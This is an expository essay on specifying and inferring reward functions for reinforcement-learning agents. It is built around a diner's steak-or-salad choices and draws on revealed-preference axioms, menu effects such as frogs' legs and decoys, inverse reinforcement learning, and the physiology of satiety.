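# Specifying objectives in reinforcement learning: the steak-dinner example and inferring preferences from choices

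## The steak dinner example and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by collecting numerical rewards. Someone has to supply the rule that assigns those rewards. If the agent works for a particular person, the rule ought to follow what that person values, and people's choices are the most plentiful evidence of what they value. But choices can be hard to interpret, because a person offered the same two dishes on two evenings may well choose a different one each time.

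In an invented example, one person chooses either steak or salad for dinner on each of eight evenings. Both dishes come from the same kitchen and cost the same. The person chooses, in order, steak, salad, salad, steak, salad, steak, steak, salad, which is four of each in no visible pattern. An observer with only this list might conclude that the person likes the two dishes equally, picks at random, or has no settled taste. The list would not help the observer plan a ninth dinner.

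It also lacks a column. The same eight evenings look like this once the observer knows what the person ate at midday:

| Evening | Lunch | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | steak |
| 2 | heavy | salad |
| 3 | heavy | salad |
| 4 | light | steak |
| 5 | heavy | salad |
| 6 | light | steak |
| 7 | light | steak |
| 8 | heavy | salad |

The person chose steak after every light lunch and salad after every heavy one. Lunch explains the apparent inconsistency, and the ninth dinner is easy to plan if someone asks about lunch first.

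An *option* is something a person can choose, such as steak or salad, and a *menu* is the set of options available when the choice is made. *Context* is anything besides the options' names that affects the choice, such as hunger, yesterday's meal, or the rest of the menu. A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, and it may hold only in a given context. A *context-dependent preference* is a ranking of the same named options that changes with the context. For example, this diner ranks steak above salad after a light lunch and reverses that ranking after a heavy one.

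The lunch column's neat fit is a little suspicious, because an observer with enough columns to try (the weather, the day of the week, the colour of the tablecloth) could probably sort any eight evenings into a pattern. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) address this problem for choices from different menus in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. If every menu may have its own ranking, every possible pattern of choice has an explanation, so they propose counting the rankings an explanation needs and treating it as less meaningful the more it uses. By that count, lunch does fairly well, since it explains eight dinners with two rankings. It is also more plausible than the tablecloth as an explanation, because a heavy lunch is an ordinary reason to want a lighter dinner.

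### Appetite and menu

The example comes in two forms. In the *appetite form*, which the eight evenings illustrate, hunger or recent meals change the choice while the menu stays the same. In the *menu form*, the other dishes on offer change the choice.

Economists have long worked with something close to the appetite form. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a set of options now and one item from that set later. Someone who strictly prefers the larger set behaves as if uncertain about their future tastes. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of a woman who does not know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner, and so prefers a restaurant that serves both. They do not say why her taste might change, but hunger could be the cause.

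In their model, *utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and it can vary with the person's hidden taste state. The value of a menu is the utility of its best dish in each state, averaged over the states the person expects. In a made-up example, a diner thinks she is equally likely to arrive hungry or full. When hungry, she values steak at 3 and salad at 1. When full, she values steak at 0 and salad at 2. A restaurant with only steak is worth half of 3 plus half of 0, or 1.5. One with only salad is worth half of 1 plus half of 2, also 1.5. A restaurant with both is worth half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5, because she can choose once she knows how hungry she is. Someone who watched her there without knowing her appetite would see her take steak about half the time, apparently at random, although she takes the dish she values more on every visit.

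The menu form goes back to the decision theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1957. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell the story. A restaurant's menu lists steak and fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter comes back to say that the menu left out frog's legs and fried snails by mistake, and that the kitchen has both. The customer then orders steak, having no wish for either frogs or snails but taking them as a sign of a kitchen that can be trusted with a steak. (The rejected dish varies with the teller. In Kalai and his co-authors' version it is chicken, and Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, make it salmon.)

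Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish cases like this from what they call state-dependence, where the state of the world affects the choice but the description of the options omits it. Their example is a consumer who chooses cold salad in very warm weather and hot soup in cold weather. The appetite form is also state-dependence, with the relevant state inside the diner. This matters for a machine that has to learn from the choices, because an agent that places the order can see and store the whole menu but cannot observe hunger directly. Unless somebody tells it about lunch, it must guess how hungry the diner is.

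### An agent that orders dinner

Suppose the household lets such an agent order its dinners. In reinforcement learning, this is a loop that repeats every evening. The *state* is the information in the agent's model about the current situation, perhaps the day of the week, the dishes on offer and the money left in the food budget. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as ordering steak or salad. Today's action can affect tomorrow's state, since a steak tonight leaves less money for the rest of the week. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, such as "salad on Mondays, steak otherwise." A policy can include "steak after a light lunch" only if the agent's state includes lunch.

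The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. Training pushes the agent towards policies that earn a large total over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards on successive evenings are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Say the budget allows one steak this week, worth a reward of 1 tonight or 2 in three days' time, when the person will be back from a long hike. With γ at 0.9, the later steak counts for 2 × 0.729, about 1.46, and the best policy waits. With γ at 0.7 it counts for 2 × 0.343, about 0.69, and the best policy orders tonight. Nothing about the person's tastes differs between the two calculations.

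Much of the theory also assumes a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. Lunch can then affect the reward for steak only if the state includes information about lunch.

In some domains the reward function is easy to write down. In chess, an example from Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. A player also cares about protecting the queen, but only as a means of winning, so the function can ignore it. Dinner has no such final score, and Van Roy thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to specify a suitable function accurately in complex settings.

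According to the notes, a real agent has to build its state from observations, using some rule to update it. The person also has a state in mind, may update it by a different rule, and values actions in that state rather than in the agent's. Anyone who wants to learn the person's rewards therefore has to infer both the values and the states they belong to. In the example of the eight dinners, the person's state included lunch, but the first version of the record used an empty state.

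### From choices back to values

If nobody can write the reward function by hand, the agent might learn it from what the person does. That requires a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's utilities produce their choices, including their errors. The crudest choice model has people always take the option with the highest utility. A more forgiving and very common one is *logistic choice*, in which the better of two options is chosen more often the larger the utility difference:

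P(steak) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(steak) − u(salad)))

If steak and salad have equal utility, the formula gives a probability of one half that the person chooses steak. The probability rises to about 73 per cent if steak's utility is one unit higher, and to about 95 per cent if it is three units higher. The formula treats the remaining salad choices as noise. When it is fitted to the eight dinners without the lunch column, the best fit is equal utilities, which implies that the person was indifferent, although they may have had a preference every evening.

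*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate it to the economists' notion of revealed preference, which also infers people's preferences from their choices. They write that work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning handles sequences in which one decision affects the next.

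*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the field to Stuart Russell's work in 1998 and a paper by Andrew Ng and Russell two years later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it could behave successfully in some domain. They favoured this over copying the policy directly because a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly. Knowing that a person values filling food when hungry helps an agent choose in a restaurant that serves neither steak nor salad, where a list of the person's past orders is of little use.

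The inference can be Bayesian, an approach that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman call inverse planning in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The observer begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The choice model gives the probability of the observed choices under each function, and the observer shifts belief towards the functions that make those choices likely. The result therefore depends on the choice model. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms use one of three standard models, all of which in effect assume that the person acts optimally apart from some noise. They expect such models to be wrong in most real situations.

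How much that matters depends on the agent's job. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes imitating a person from learning what the person prefers. For imitation, the inferred preferences don't have to match the person's real ones as long as they improve the copying, but they do have to match if the aim is to learn what the person prefers. A household agent with a mistaken reward function could reproduce past orders quite well and then go badly wrong on the first evening that calls for something new.

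### Three questions for the household agent

Whether the choices on the eight evenings conflict depends on whether "steak" after a light lunch and "steak" after a heavy one count as the same option. Without a principle for deciding this, an observer could call almost any change in choice inconsistent by ignoring context, or explain away every inconsistency by treating the same dish in a different context as a new option.

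Even choices that do not conflict can have more than one explanation. The person may take salad after a heavy lunch because a full stomach makes steak unappealing, or because two large meals in a day seem unhealthy. Both explanations fit all eight dinners. Van Roy points to this ambiguity when he observes that a choice between two menu items may depend on their expected effect on future health as well as on what the person enjoys now. Richer data can sometimes help, though the household agent has only the person's orders. In Ahn and Sarver's model, choices between restaurants alone do not determine how likely the diner thinks each taste state is or how large her utilities are in each. Adding her choices at the table determines both, provided she anticipates her own tastes correctly.

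AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach to specifying an agent's objective, in both theory and practice, is to define a person's values by their preferences and represent those preferences as a utility or reward function. The paper lists changing preferences among the difficulties with this approach.

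Small errors in the reward function can lead to very bad behavior. Van Roy gives an example with three states. The agent spends long stretches in a common state with zero reward. To leave, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for another long wait. Suppose the designer instead assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20, reasonably enough, because it leads to the goal. If M is large enough and the wait is long enough, the best policy under the new rewards is to enter the intermediate state and stay there forever. The agent then receives M/20 per step under the designer's function, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy could achieve. Similarly, an agent that credited salad itself with the value of the health it was supposed to bring could keep ordering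 it for someone who had already lost too much weight.

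## When two choices count as inconsistent

By one standard test, the person who ate the eight dinners was inconsistent by the second evening. Steak and salad were on offer both times, and the person took steak on the first evening and salad on the second, so each dish was chosen over the other. Economists designed the test for choices from different menus, and it gives some odd results even for those.

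### Revealed preference and its axioms

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to anyone's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the simplest form of this idea, *revealed preference*. People reveal that one option is at least as good as another when they choose it from a menu that contains both. Someone who orders steak when salad is also on the menu reveals that they rank steak at least as high as salad, but they reveal nothing about salad if they order steak because the kitchen has nothing else.

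The *weak axiom of revealed preference* forbids contradictions between such rankings. If a person chooses steak from a menu that includes salad, they may not choose salad and reject steak from any other menu that has both. Suppose the person orders steak on Monday from a menu of steak, salad and soup, and Tuesday's menu is steak, salad and fish. Ordering steak again satisfies the axiom, and so does ordering fish, which was not available on Monday, but ordering salad violates it.

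*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* concerns a single menu that grows or shrinks. If a person orders steak from a menu of steak, salad and soup and then learns that the soup has run out, staying with steak satisfies the condition and switching to salad breaks it, because the person had already passed over the soup. The condition also allows someone who picks salad over steak to switch to soup when soup is added to the menu, but not to switch to steak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this Chernoff's condition and count it among the weakest consistency conditions in the literature. The weak axiom amounts to this condition plus a rule about ties. If a person is equally content with steak or salad, adding soup cannot leave them content with steak but not with salad.

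People's choices vary, so psychologists usually test versions of independence that concern probabilities. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. The weak form requires only that two options keep the same order, ranked by how often people choose each, whatever else is on offer. The strong form, which goes back to Luce, requires the ratio of their choice probabilities to stay the same. Logistic choice implies the strong form because it gives each dish on a menu a probability proportional to e^u, so the ratio of the probability of ordering steak to that of ordering salad is e^(u(steak) − u(salad)) regardless of the other dishes. A household agent that uses logistic choice therefore assumes independence before it observes any choices.

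Nobody satisfies these conditions perfectly, even when the menu stays the same. Rieskamp and his co-authors review experiments in which people saw the same pair of gambles twice and changed their choice about a quarter of the time. In a large study by John Hey, 53 people made the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions. On average, they changed 11 per cent of their choices between the first two sessions and 9 per cent between the last two. None of them repeated all their first-session choices in the second session. Hey's participants could not declare a tie, so some of these reversals may only reflect indifference. Even so, reversals are common enough that a single broken axiom is weak evidence about someone's character.

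### The diner and the frogs' legs

Luce and Raiffa challenged an axiom of this kind with a restaurant story in *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a chapter of their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man in an unfamiliar city walks into a modest restaurant, and the waiter offers him salmon for $2.50 or steak for $4.00. He would order steak if he knew the restaurant was first-rate, but he knows nothing about it and the steak costs more, so he orders salmon. The waiter then returns and says that fried snails and frogs' legs are also available, at $4.50 each. The man detests both and would choose salmon over either. "Splendid," he replies, "I'll change my order to steak."

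The man likes the new dishes less than one that was already available. Under the axiom, adding such dishes should not change which of the old options is best, but he switched. Luce and Raiffa do not think his switch is unreasonable, because what he learned about the kitchen makes a bad steak less likely.

Suppose that, after allowing for price, the man values a good steak at 10, a bad steak at 0, and salmon at 6 whoever cooks it. Half the restaurants in the city are good, and frogs' legs are available in 40 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the poor ones. When the waiter names only steak and salmon, the absence of frogs' legs lowers the probability that the kitchen is good from 0.5 to about 0.39. Steak is then worth 3.9 on average, so he chooses salmon. When the waiter adds that frogs' legs are available, the probability rises to about 0.89 and steak is worth 8.9, so he chooses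 steak. His choice changes because his beliefs about the kitchen change, while the values he places on good steak, bad steak and salmon stay the same.

Luce and Raiffa keep the axiom on the condition that adding options does not change what the person believes about the state of the world. If it does, the analyst must redescribe the problem until the available options no longer affect those beliefs. They also give a case where no such redescription comes to mind. A doctor who must say whether a patient has tuberculosis decides that he does. The nurse points out that the doctor may also answer "undecided", an option that gives no new information about the patient's lungs. The doctor then changes the answer to "not tubercular".

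A better-known story of the same type appears in *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?*. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, offered apple pie or lemon tart, asks for the tart. The waiter returns to say that there is also ice cream, and Morgenbesser says that in that case he will have the pie. It is a joke because the ice cream seems to have nothing to do with it. (A determined defender could still find a reason. A kitchen with ice cream might put some on the pie.)

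### A utility for every dish on every menu

Srivastava and Schrater turn the frogs' legs story into a model of learning. Their diner does not start with a utility for each dish. He has memories of past dinners in different sorts of restaurant, and from these he gets the probability that a given dish is the best choice in a given sort. Combining the restaurants gives each dish a score:

R(dish) = Σ p(best | dish, c) · p(dish | c) · p(c) / Σ p(dish | c) · p(c)

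The sums are over the types of restaurant, c. Here p(c) is the probability the diner assigns to being in a restaurant of type c, and p(dish | c) is the probability that such a restaurant offers the dish. In the example, every restaurant offers both dishes, so p(dish | c) is 1 and the score is the average of the remembered values, weighted by p(c).

In poor restaurants, salmon has a remembered value of 0.7 and steak 0.3. In good restaurants these are reversed. When the waiter offers only salmon and steak, the diner takes the restaurant to be a poor one, scores salmon at 0.7 and steak at 0.3, and orders salmon. Then he hears about the frogs' legs. If he now gives probability 0.4 to a poor restaurant and 0.6 to a good one, the scores are

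salmon: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

steak: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

and he switches. The switch happens whenever the probability of a poor restaurant falls below one half. In the 2012 model that probability comes from the diner's history of menus. A later version, which Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, describe, specifies how the menu itself changes it. A menu brings to mind remembered situations with overlapping menus, and the greater the overlap, the more likely the diner is to recall them.

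The 2012 paper makes a much stronger claim along the way. It says that no utility function over pairs of an option and a context can produce the diner's behaviour, and that decision theory must therefore give up absolute utilities. The claim is easy to test by trying to write such a function down. The model's own scores will do:

| | Menu: salmon, steak | Menu: salmon, steak, frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|
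| Salmon | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Steak | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Each cell assigns a number to one pair of a dish and a menu. A diner who picks the dish with the highest number in each menu's column orders salmon from the short menu and steak from the long one. The frogs' legs can have any low number. A function that fits both choices therefore exists, so the claim that none does is false.

The proof goes wrong when Srivastava and Schrater replace every pair of a dish and its context with the set of all options. They reason that a context, in their set-up, is itself a collection of options, so a dish together with its context is only a part of that set. The replacement gives both columns of the table the same heading, and steak cannot score both above and below salmon in a single column. But the short menu and the long menu are different sets, so they can have separate columns. The story does rule out a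 table with one column for all menus, where each dish has the same number wherever it appears.

Srivastava and Schrater's model is still useful because it makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if the menu is always part of the option's description, so that "steak from a menu of two" and "steak from a menu of three" are separate options, violating any of the usual axioms becomes logically impossible, because no option appears on more than one menu. But choices from one menu then give no information about choices from another. Ten dishes can form 1,023 different menus, which gives a table of 5,120 dish-menu pairs, and an agent could fill in five thousand entries correctly without knowing what to put in the rest. The diner in Srivastava and Schrater's model fills in the whole table from four remembered values and a belief about the restaurant.

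### Sen's argument

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a more general conclusion from stories like these. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He thought the idea of purely internal consistency was confused, and in a related essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he answered yes to the question in the title.

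In one of his examples, a fruit tray at a party holds several pears and one apple, and a guest takes a pear. He would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks independence as plainly as the frogs' legs example did, but anyone who knows that polite people leave the last fruit of its kind for others will see nothing wrong with it. In another example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor is happy to stay for tea but hurries home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

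Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that the guest's behaviour breaks the condition when described purely as choices of fruit, but looks sensible once an observer knows that he also cares about manners. They conclude that the condition's appeal as a test of rationality depends on what the observer knows about the guest's aims. If he cared only about fruit, the same two choices would be evidence of confusion.

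They also separate two ways in which a menu can matter. The cocaine and frogs' legs examples involve *menu-dependent information*. The visitor cares what sort of person the host is, and the diner cares how good the steak is. Both concerns make sense without mentioning a menu, which only gives them evidence about the host and the steak. The apple example involves a *menu-dependent criterion*, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is on the tray. The guest learns nothing about apples from the tray and would behave the same way if he knew everything about them.

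Some economists replied that they could save the theory by describing the options better. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, for example, proposed removing from each menu whatever a social norm forbids, then testing whether people choose consistently among the remaining options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find this too strict, since people sometimes break a norm when they want something badly enough. A guest who has not eaten a mango for five years may well take the last one, though he would leave the last pear.

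Their own, more flexible repair has the analyst decide, for each dish, which menus count as equivalent, meaning that choosing the dish from any of them has the same relevant features. On a shared platter at home, taking the only steak differs from taking one of two, but taking one of two is no different from taking one of five. "Steak" therefore becomes two options, "the last steak" and "a steak with more left". A person who takes steak when there are two and salad when there are five still violates the condition, and manners don't explain the change.

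But the analyst has to know about manners to draw the line there, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the repair supports Sen. When choices break an axiom, at least one of two assumptions is wrong: that the options are described by what the person cares about, or that the person chooses consistently among options described that way. An observer can't tell which from the choices alone, and can say only that the behaviour is incoherent if the description of the options is correct and complete.

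### How finely may an observer divide the options?

The person's eight dinner choices are consistent if the options are "steak when hungry", "steak when full", "salad when hungry" and "salad when full". But redefining the options can make anyone's choices consistent. Even a person who really did choose at random could say that Tuesday's steak and Wednesday's steak are different options.

The axioms themselves do not limit how finely an analyst can split the options either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that dividing options by equivalent menus never makes a set of choices break a standard condition it previously satisfied, and can make it satisfy one it previously broke. Someone who cared only about making behaviour look consistent would therefore have no reason to stop splitting.

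The philosopher John Broome recognized this problem and proposed treating two options as different only if the difference between them justifies a preference. In his example, a man called Maurice chooses between two holidays at a time, and his choices form a cycle. He picks Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, mountaineering over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him.

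Circular preferences like these can cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stamp collector with circular preferences who pays a dealer ten cents for each swap and ends up with the original stamp and less money, after which the cycle can repeat. Maurice's preferences aren't circular if "home" is really two options, staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. He can then rank home-instead-of-Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home-instead-of-mountaineering. Under Broome's rule, he can count these as two options only if turning down the mountains makes staying at home worse in a way that justifies caring about it. That condition is met if cowardice is a real failing and he would be showing it. Otherwise, he has one option called "home" and his preferences are irrational.

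The rule gives the answer most people would want in the dinner example. Hunger changes what a person gets from a steak, so a preference between steak when hungry and steak when full is easy to justify. A preference between steak on a white tablecloth and steak on a blue one usually isn't, so an observer may not treat reversed choices as consistent just because the tablecloth changed.

This rule conflicts with a view that many economists and philosophers would like to hold, that reason requires people's preferences to fit together but does not otherwise tell them what to want. Philosophers call this a moderate Humean view, after David Hume. Broome argues that the view cannot stand on its own, because without some judgement about which preferences are reasonable, outcomes can be split without limit and the requirement to be consistent rules nothing out. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory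 and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, takes up the same worry in criticising attempts to rescue the axioms by describing outcomes more finely.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory starts from a description of the problem that already contains everything relevant to the decision-maker, and that the theory was never meant to establish whether that description is legitimate. On this reply, consistency constrains people, but only once someone has supplied a description from outside the theory. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to an observer who has to infer the description from choices alone.

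Whether two choices are inconsistent also depends on whose reasons count. Suppose a diner once became badly ill after a meal on a blue tablecloth, and has since ordered salad when the cloth is blue and steak otherwise, while agreeing that the cloth has nothing to do with the food. Under Broome's rule, options differ only where the difference justifies a preference, so steak is the same option on any cloth and the diner's choices are inconsistent. The choices are consistent, though odd, if options differ wherever the diner cares about the difference. This finer description would be better for predicting the diner's next order. Broome's might be better for determining whether the diner would be worse off with steak, but an agent using it would need a view on which reasons are good before it could learn anything from the orders.

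### Decoys in the laboratory

Stories can show only that a sensible person could break the axioms. Psychologists have also looked for reversals in experiments, mostly by adding a *decoy*, an extra option designed to change which of the original two people choose.

An *attraction effect* occurs when the decoy is plainly worse than one of the original options and makes that option more popular. For example, putting a 200-gram steak at $27 next to a 250-gram steak at $25 might sell more of the larger steak. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic experiment, in which 93 participants chose between pairs of cars, restaurants, beers and so on. Each pair involved a trade-off, such as a better product at a higher price. Two weeks later, the participants chose again from the same pairs with decoys added, and the share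 of the option that beat the decoy rose nine percentage points. Simple changes of mind would not readily produce this rise, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

A later study asked people to choose among three gambles. The two main ones were an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15. The third, a decoy, was sometimes a 78 per cent chance of $10, which is worse than the first in both respects, and sometimes a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both respects. In about a fifth of cases, people switched between the main gambles when the decoy changed, each time picking the one that beat the decoy. Someone who chose between the main gambles by tossing a coin would do this a quarter of the time, so the evidence for a decoy effect is how far this rate exceeds the rate of switches in the opposite direction.

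The attraction effect matters especially for the household agent because a diner's hidden hunger cannot explain it, unless hunger and the menu happen to vary together. Suppose, as in Ahn and Sarver's model, that a diner's tastes vary with a hidden state and do not depend on the menu. Adding a dish can then make the diner choose steak less often but not more often, because steak can be the best of three dishes only if it was already the best of two. Any rise in steak's share after a dish is added therefore needs another explanation.

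There is serious doubt about how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 people, where participants could taste, see or otherwise experience at least one feature of the products. None showed an attraction effect. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a grape drink diluted to half strength. Normal grape was chosen by 53 per cent of those who weren't given the diluted drink and 39 per cent of those who were. The diluted drink seems to have put people off grape, although a difference that size could just about be chance.

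Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how they were presented. In a study of 507 people choosing between gambles, adding a decoy doubled the riskier gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent when the odds appeared as numbers, but raised it only from 24 to 26 per cent when the odds appeared as the shaded part of a wheel. In a study of televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 per cent when picture quality was given as numerical ratings, and lowered it from 53 to 35 per cent when photographs replaced the ratings. But in a much larger follow-up, the decoy had no effect on people who saw photographs. The researchers also failed to reproduce earlier reports of the effect with realistic products.

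The attraction effect seems real when options are presented as rows of numbers, and weak or absent for most other options. Dinner falls somewhere in between, because people sometimes choose it from a delivery app that lists prices, ratings and delivery times, much like the experiments that found the effect, and sometimes by looking at a plate of food on the next table.

In a *similarity effect*, the new option closely resembles an existing one and takes choices mainly from it. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the original example, a thought experiment in which a music lover slightly prefers a Beethoven recording to a Debussy one. Adding a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony splits the Beethoven choices, and the Debussy becomes the most likely choice of the three. Similarly, suppose a person orders salad on 55 per cent of evenings and steak on 45 per cent, and the restaurant then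 adds a second, nearly identical salad. If each salad gets half the salad evenings, each is ordered 27.5 per cent of the time, and steak becomes the most frequent order.

This breaks even the weak form of independence. Logistic choice fitted to the two-dish menu wrongly predicts about 35 per cent for each salad and 29 per cent for steak, as though the second salad had given the person a new reason to avoid meat. But the person's preference does not reverse at any individual dinner. The person wants salad on some evenings and steak on others, and adding a second salad does not change that. Rieskamp and colleagues give a similar explanation for a car market in which some buyers care mostly about price and others about comfort, so a new cheap car takes its sales from the old cheap car. Unobserved hunger could produce a similarity effect in one diner, even if what the diner wants when hungry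 and when full stays the same.

The *compromise effect* is a shift towards whichever option is in the middle. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson, people choosing between two cameras, one better and more expensive than the other, were roughly evenly split. When Simonson offered three cameras, people chose the middle one more often than either extreme. Amos Tversky and Simonson explained this by assuming that disadvantages weigh more heavily than advantages of the same size, and increasingly so as they grow. The middle camera has small disadvantages compared with each of the others, while the cheapest and the most expensive each have a large disadvantage compared with the other. This theory cannot produce similarity effects, as Rieskamp and colleagues prove, and Tversky's earlier theory of those effects cannot produce compromise effects.

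### Which reversals does information explain?

Information can explain some of these cases. A diner who doesn't know what a steak should cost can learn something from a list of prices, and choosing the middle-priced steak is a reasonable response. The attraction experiments with gambles are harder to explain this way, because the probability and prize of each gamble are already on the page, and adding a third gamble gives no new information about the other two.

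Howes and colleagues think the decoy does add information if people cannot calculate exactly. In their model, a person makes an error-prone estimate of each gamble's value and also judges, with some error, which gamble has the higher probability and which has the higher prize. If one gamble beats another on both counts, that is weak evidence that it is good, so the best choice shifts towards it. In simulations, the model reverses its choices much as people do and earns more on average than a version that uses only the value estimates. On this account, the decoy gives people information about their own uncertain estimates, whereas the frogs' legs gave information about the kitchen.

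That is a reasonable defence of the people in the experiments, but it holds only if decoys are a fair sample of the alternatives. If a restaurant lists an overpriced steak to sell the one beside it, the second steak's advantage over the first is evidence only of how the restaurant sets its prices. A diner who switches because of the overpriced steak has been misled by a generally useful habit.

A practical way to sort the cases is to supply the information by another route and see whether the choices change. If a trusted friend tells Luce and Raiffa's diner beforehand that the kitchen is excellent, he should order steak whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. If someone works out the gambles' expected values for the participants, reversals caused by poor arithmetic should become rarer. The party guest will still leave the last apple however much he learns about apples, because he is being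 polite. And if Morgenbesser still wants the pie after the waiter has assured him that it comes without ice cream, he has no remaining justification for switching.

The household agent would need to learn something different in each case. It should learn from the frogs' legs that the diner cares about how well a kitchen cooks steak, and it should keep ordering steak from good kitchens even if they have never served frogs' legs. It should learn from the apple to take into account what is left on the plate. If an overpriced steak on the delivery app pushed the diner towards the one beside it, the agent should be slow to conclude that the diner now likes that steak more, since the preference may vanish when the app removes the decoy.

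## How hunger and satiety change what food is worth

Lunch can affect what a diner orders for dinner. It supplies energy, so the body needs less in the evening. It also changes how pleasant food is, and some foods may lose more of their appeal than others. The diner orders before tasting anything, so the choice depends on how pleasant they expect the steak to be, which they learned partly from earlier steaks. Need, pleasure and expectation usually rise and fall together, but experimenters have separated them.

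All three differ from a lasting *taste* for steak. People form their likes and dislikes over a lifetime, mainly by learning, according to *Differential Patterns of Food Appreciation during Consumption of a Simple Food*. For instance, they come to like a new flavour because it accompanied one they already liked or because nourishment followed it. An *appetite* is a desire for the food now. Someone who loves steak and has just finished a large one still has the taste but no appetite. The person who ate the eight dinners may have had steady tastes and an appetite that depended on lunch.

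### Pleasure and the body's needs

Around 1970 the physiologist Michel Cabanac asked people who had not eaten to rate the smell of orange syrup repeatedly for an hour. They found it pleasant throughout, according to *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception*. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose in water, their ratings fell steeply over the hour. Cabanac coined the word *alliesthesia*, from the Greek for "changed sensation", to describe how pleasure depends on the state of the body.

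Cabanac's group tested whether the glucose had simply made people bored with sweetness, and Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) summarise the results in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*. People who swilled sugar solution around their mouths and spat it out liked it as much as before. Glucose that went through a tube straight into the stomach or duodenum made sweet solutions less pleasant, even though nobody had tasted it, and the effect peaked after about 45 minutes. Glucose did not make salty solutions less pleasant, and a meal made food smells less pleasant but not other smells.

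The gut can therefore lower the pleasure of food without signals from the mouth. It seems much less able to make food worth seeking, as an experiment with water shows. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe how thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly to the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had drunk enough. The second group never switched to it, although the water would have met the same need. In related tests, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, whichever way it reached the stomach.

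### Tiring of one food

Cabanac's glucose took most of an hour to have its full effect, but diners can lose interest in a dish within minutes. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how Edmund Rolls came across a reason while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron responded to the sight of food but stopped responding once the monkey had eaten its fill of something sweet. When Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, the neuron responded strongly again.

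Rolls and his co-authors looked for the same effect in people. They had 32 students taste eight foods, including chicken, roast beef, chocolate and bread, and rate each from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each student then ate one of the foods until satisfied and rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the rating of the food they had eaten had fallen by 0.97 on average, and the ratings of the others by 0.27. After twenty minutes, the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. The researchers named the effect *sensory-specific satiety* because two minutes leaves little time for digestion. Roast beef stayed pleasant to the students who ate it, but only four students ate each food, which is too few to show that beef is an exception.

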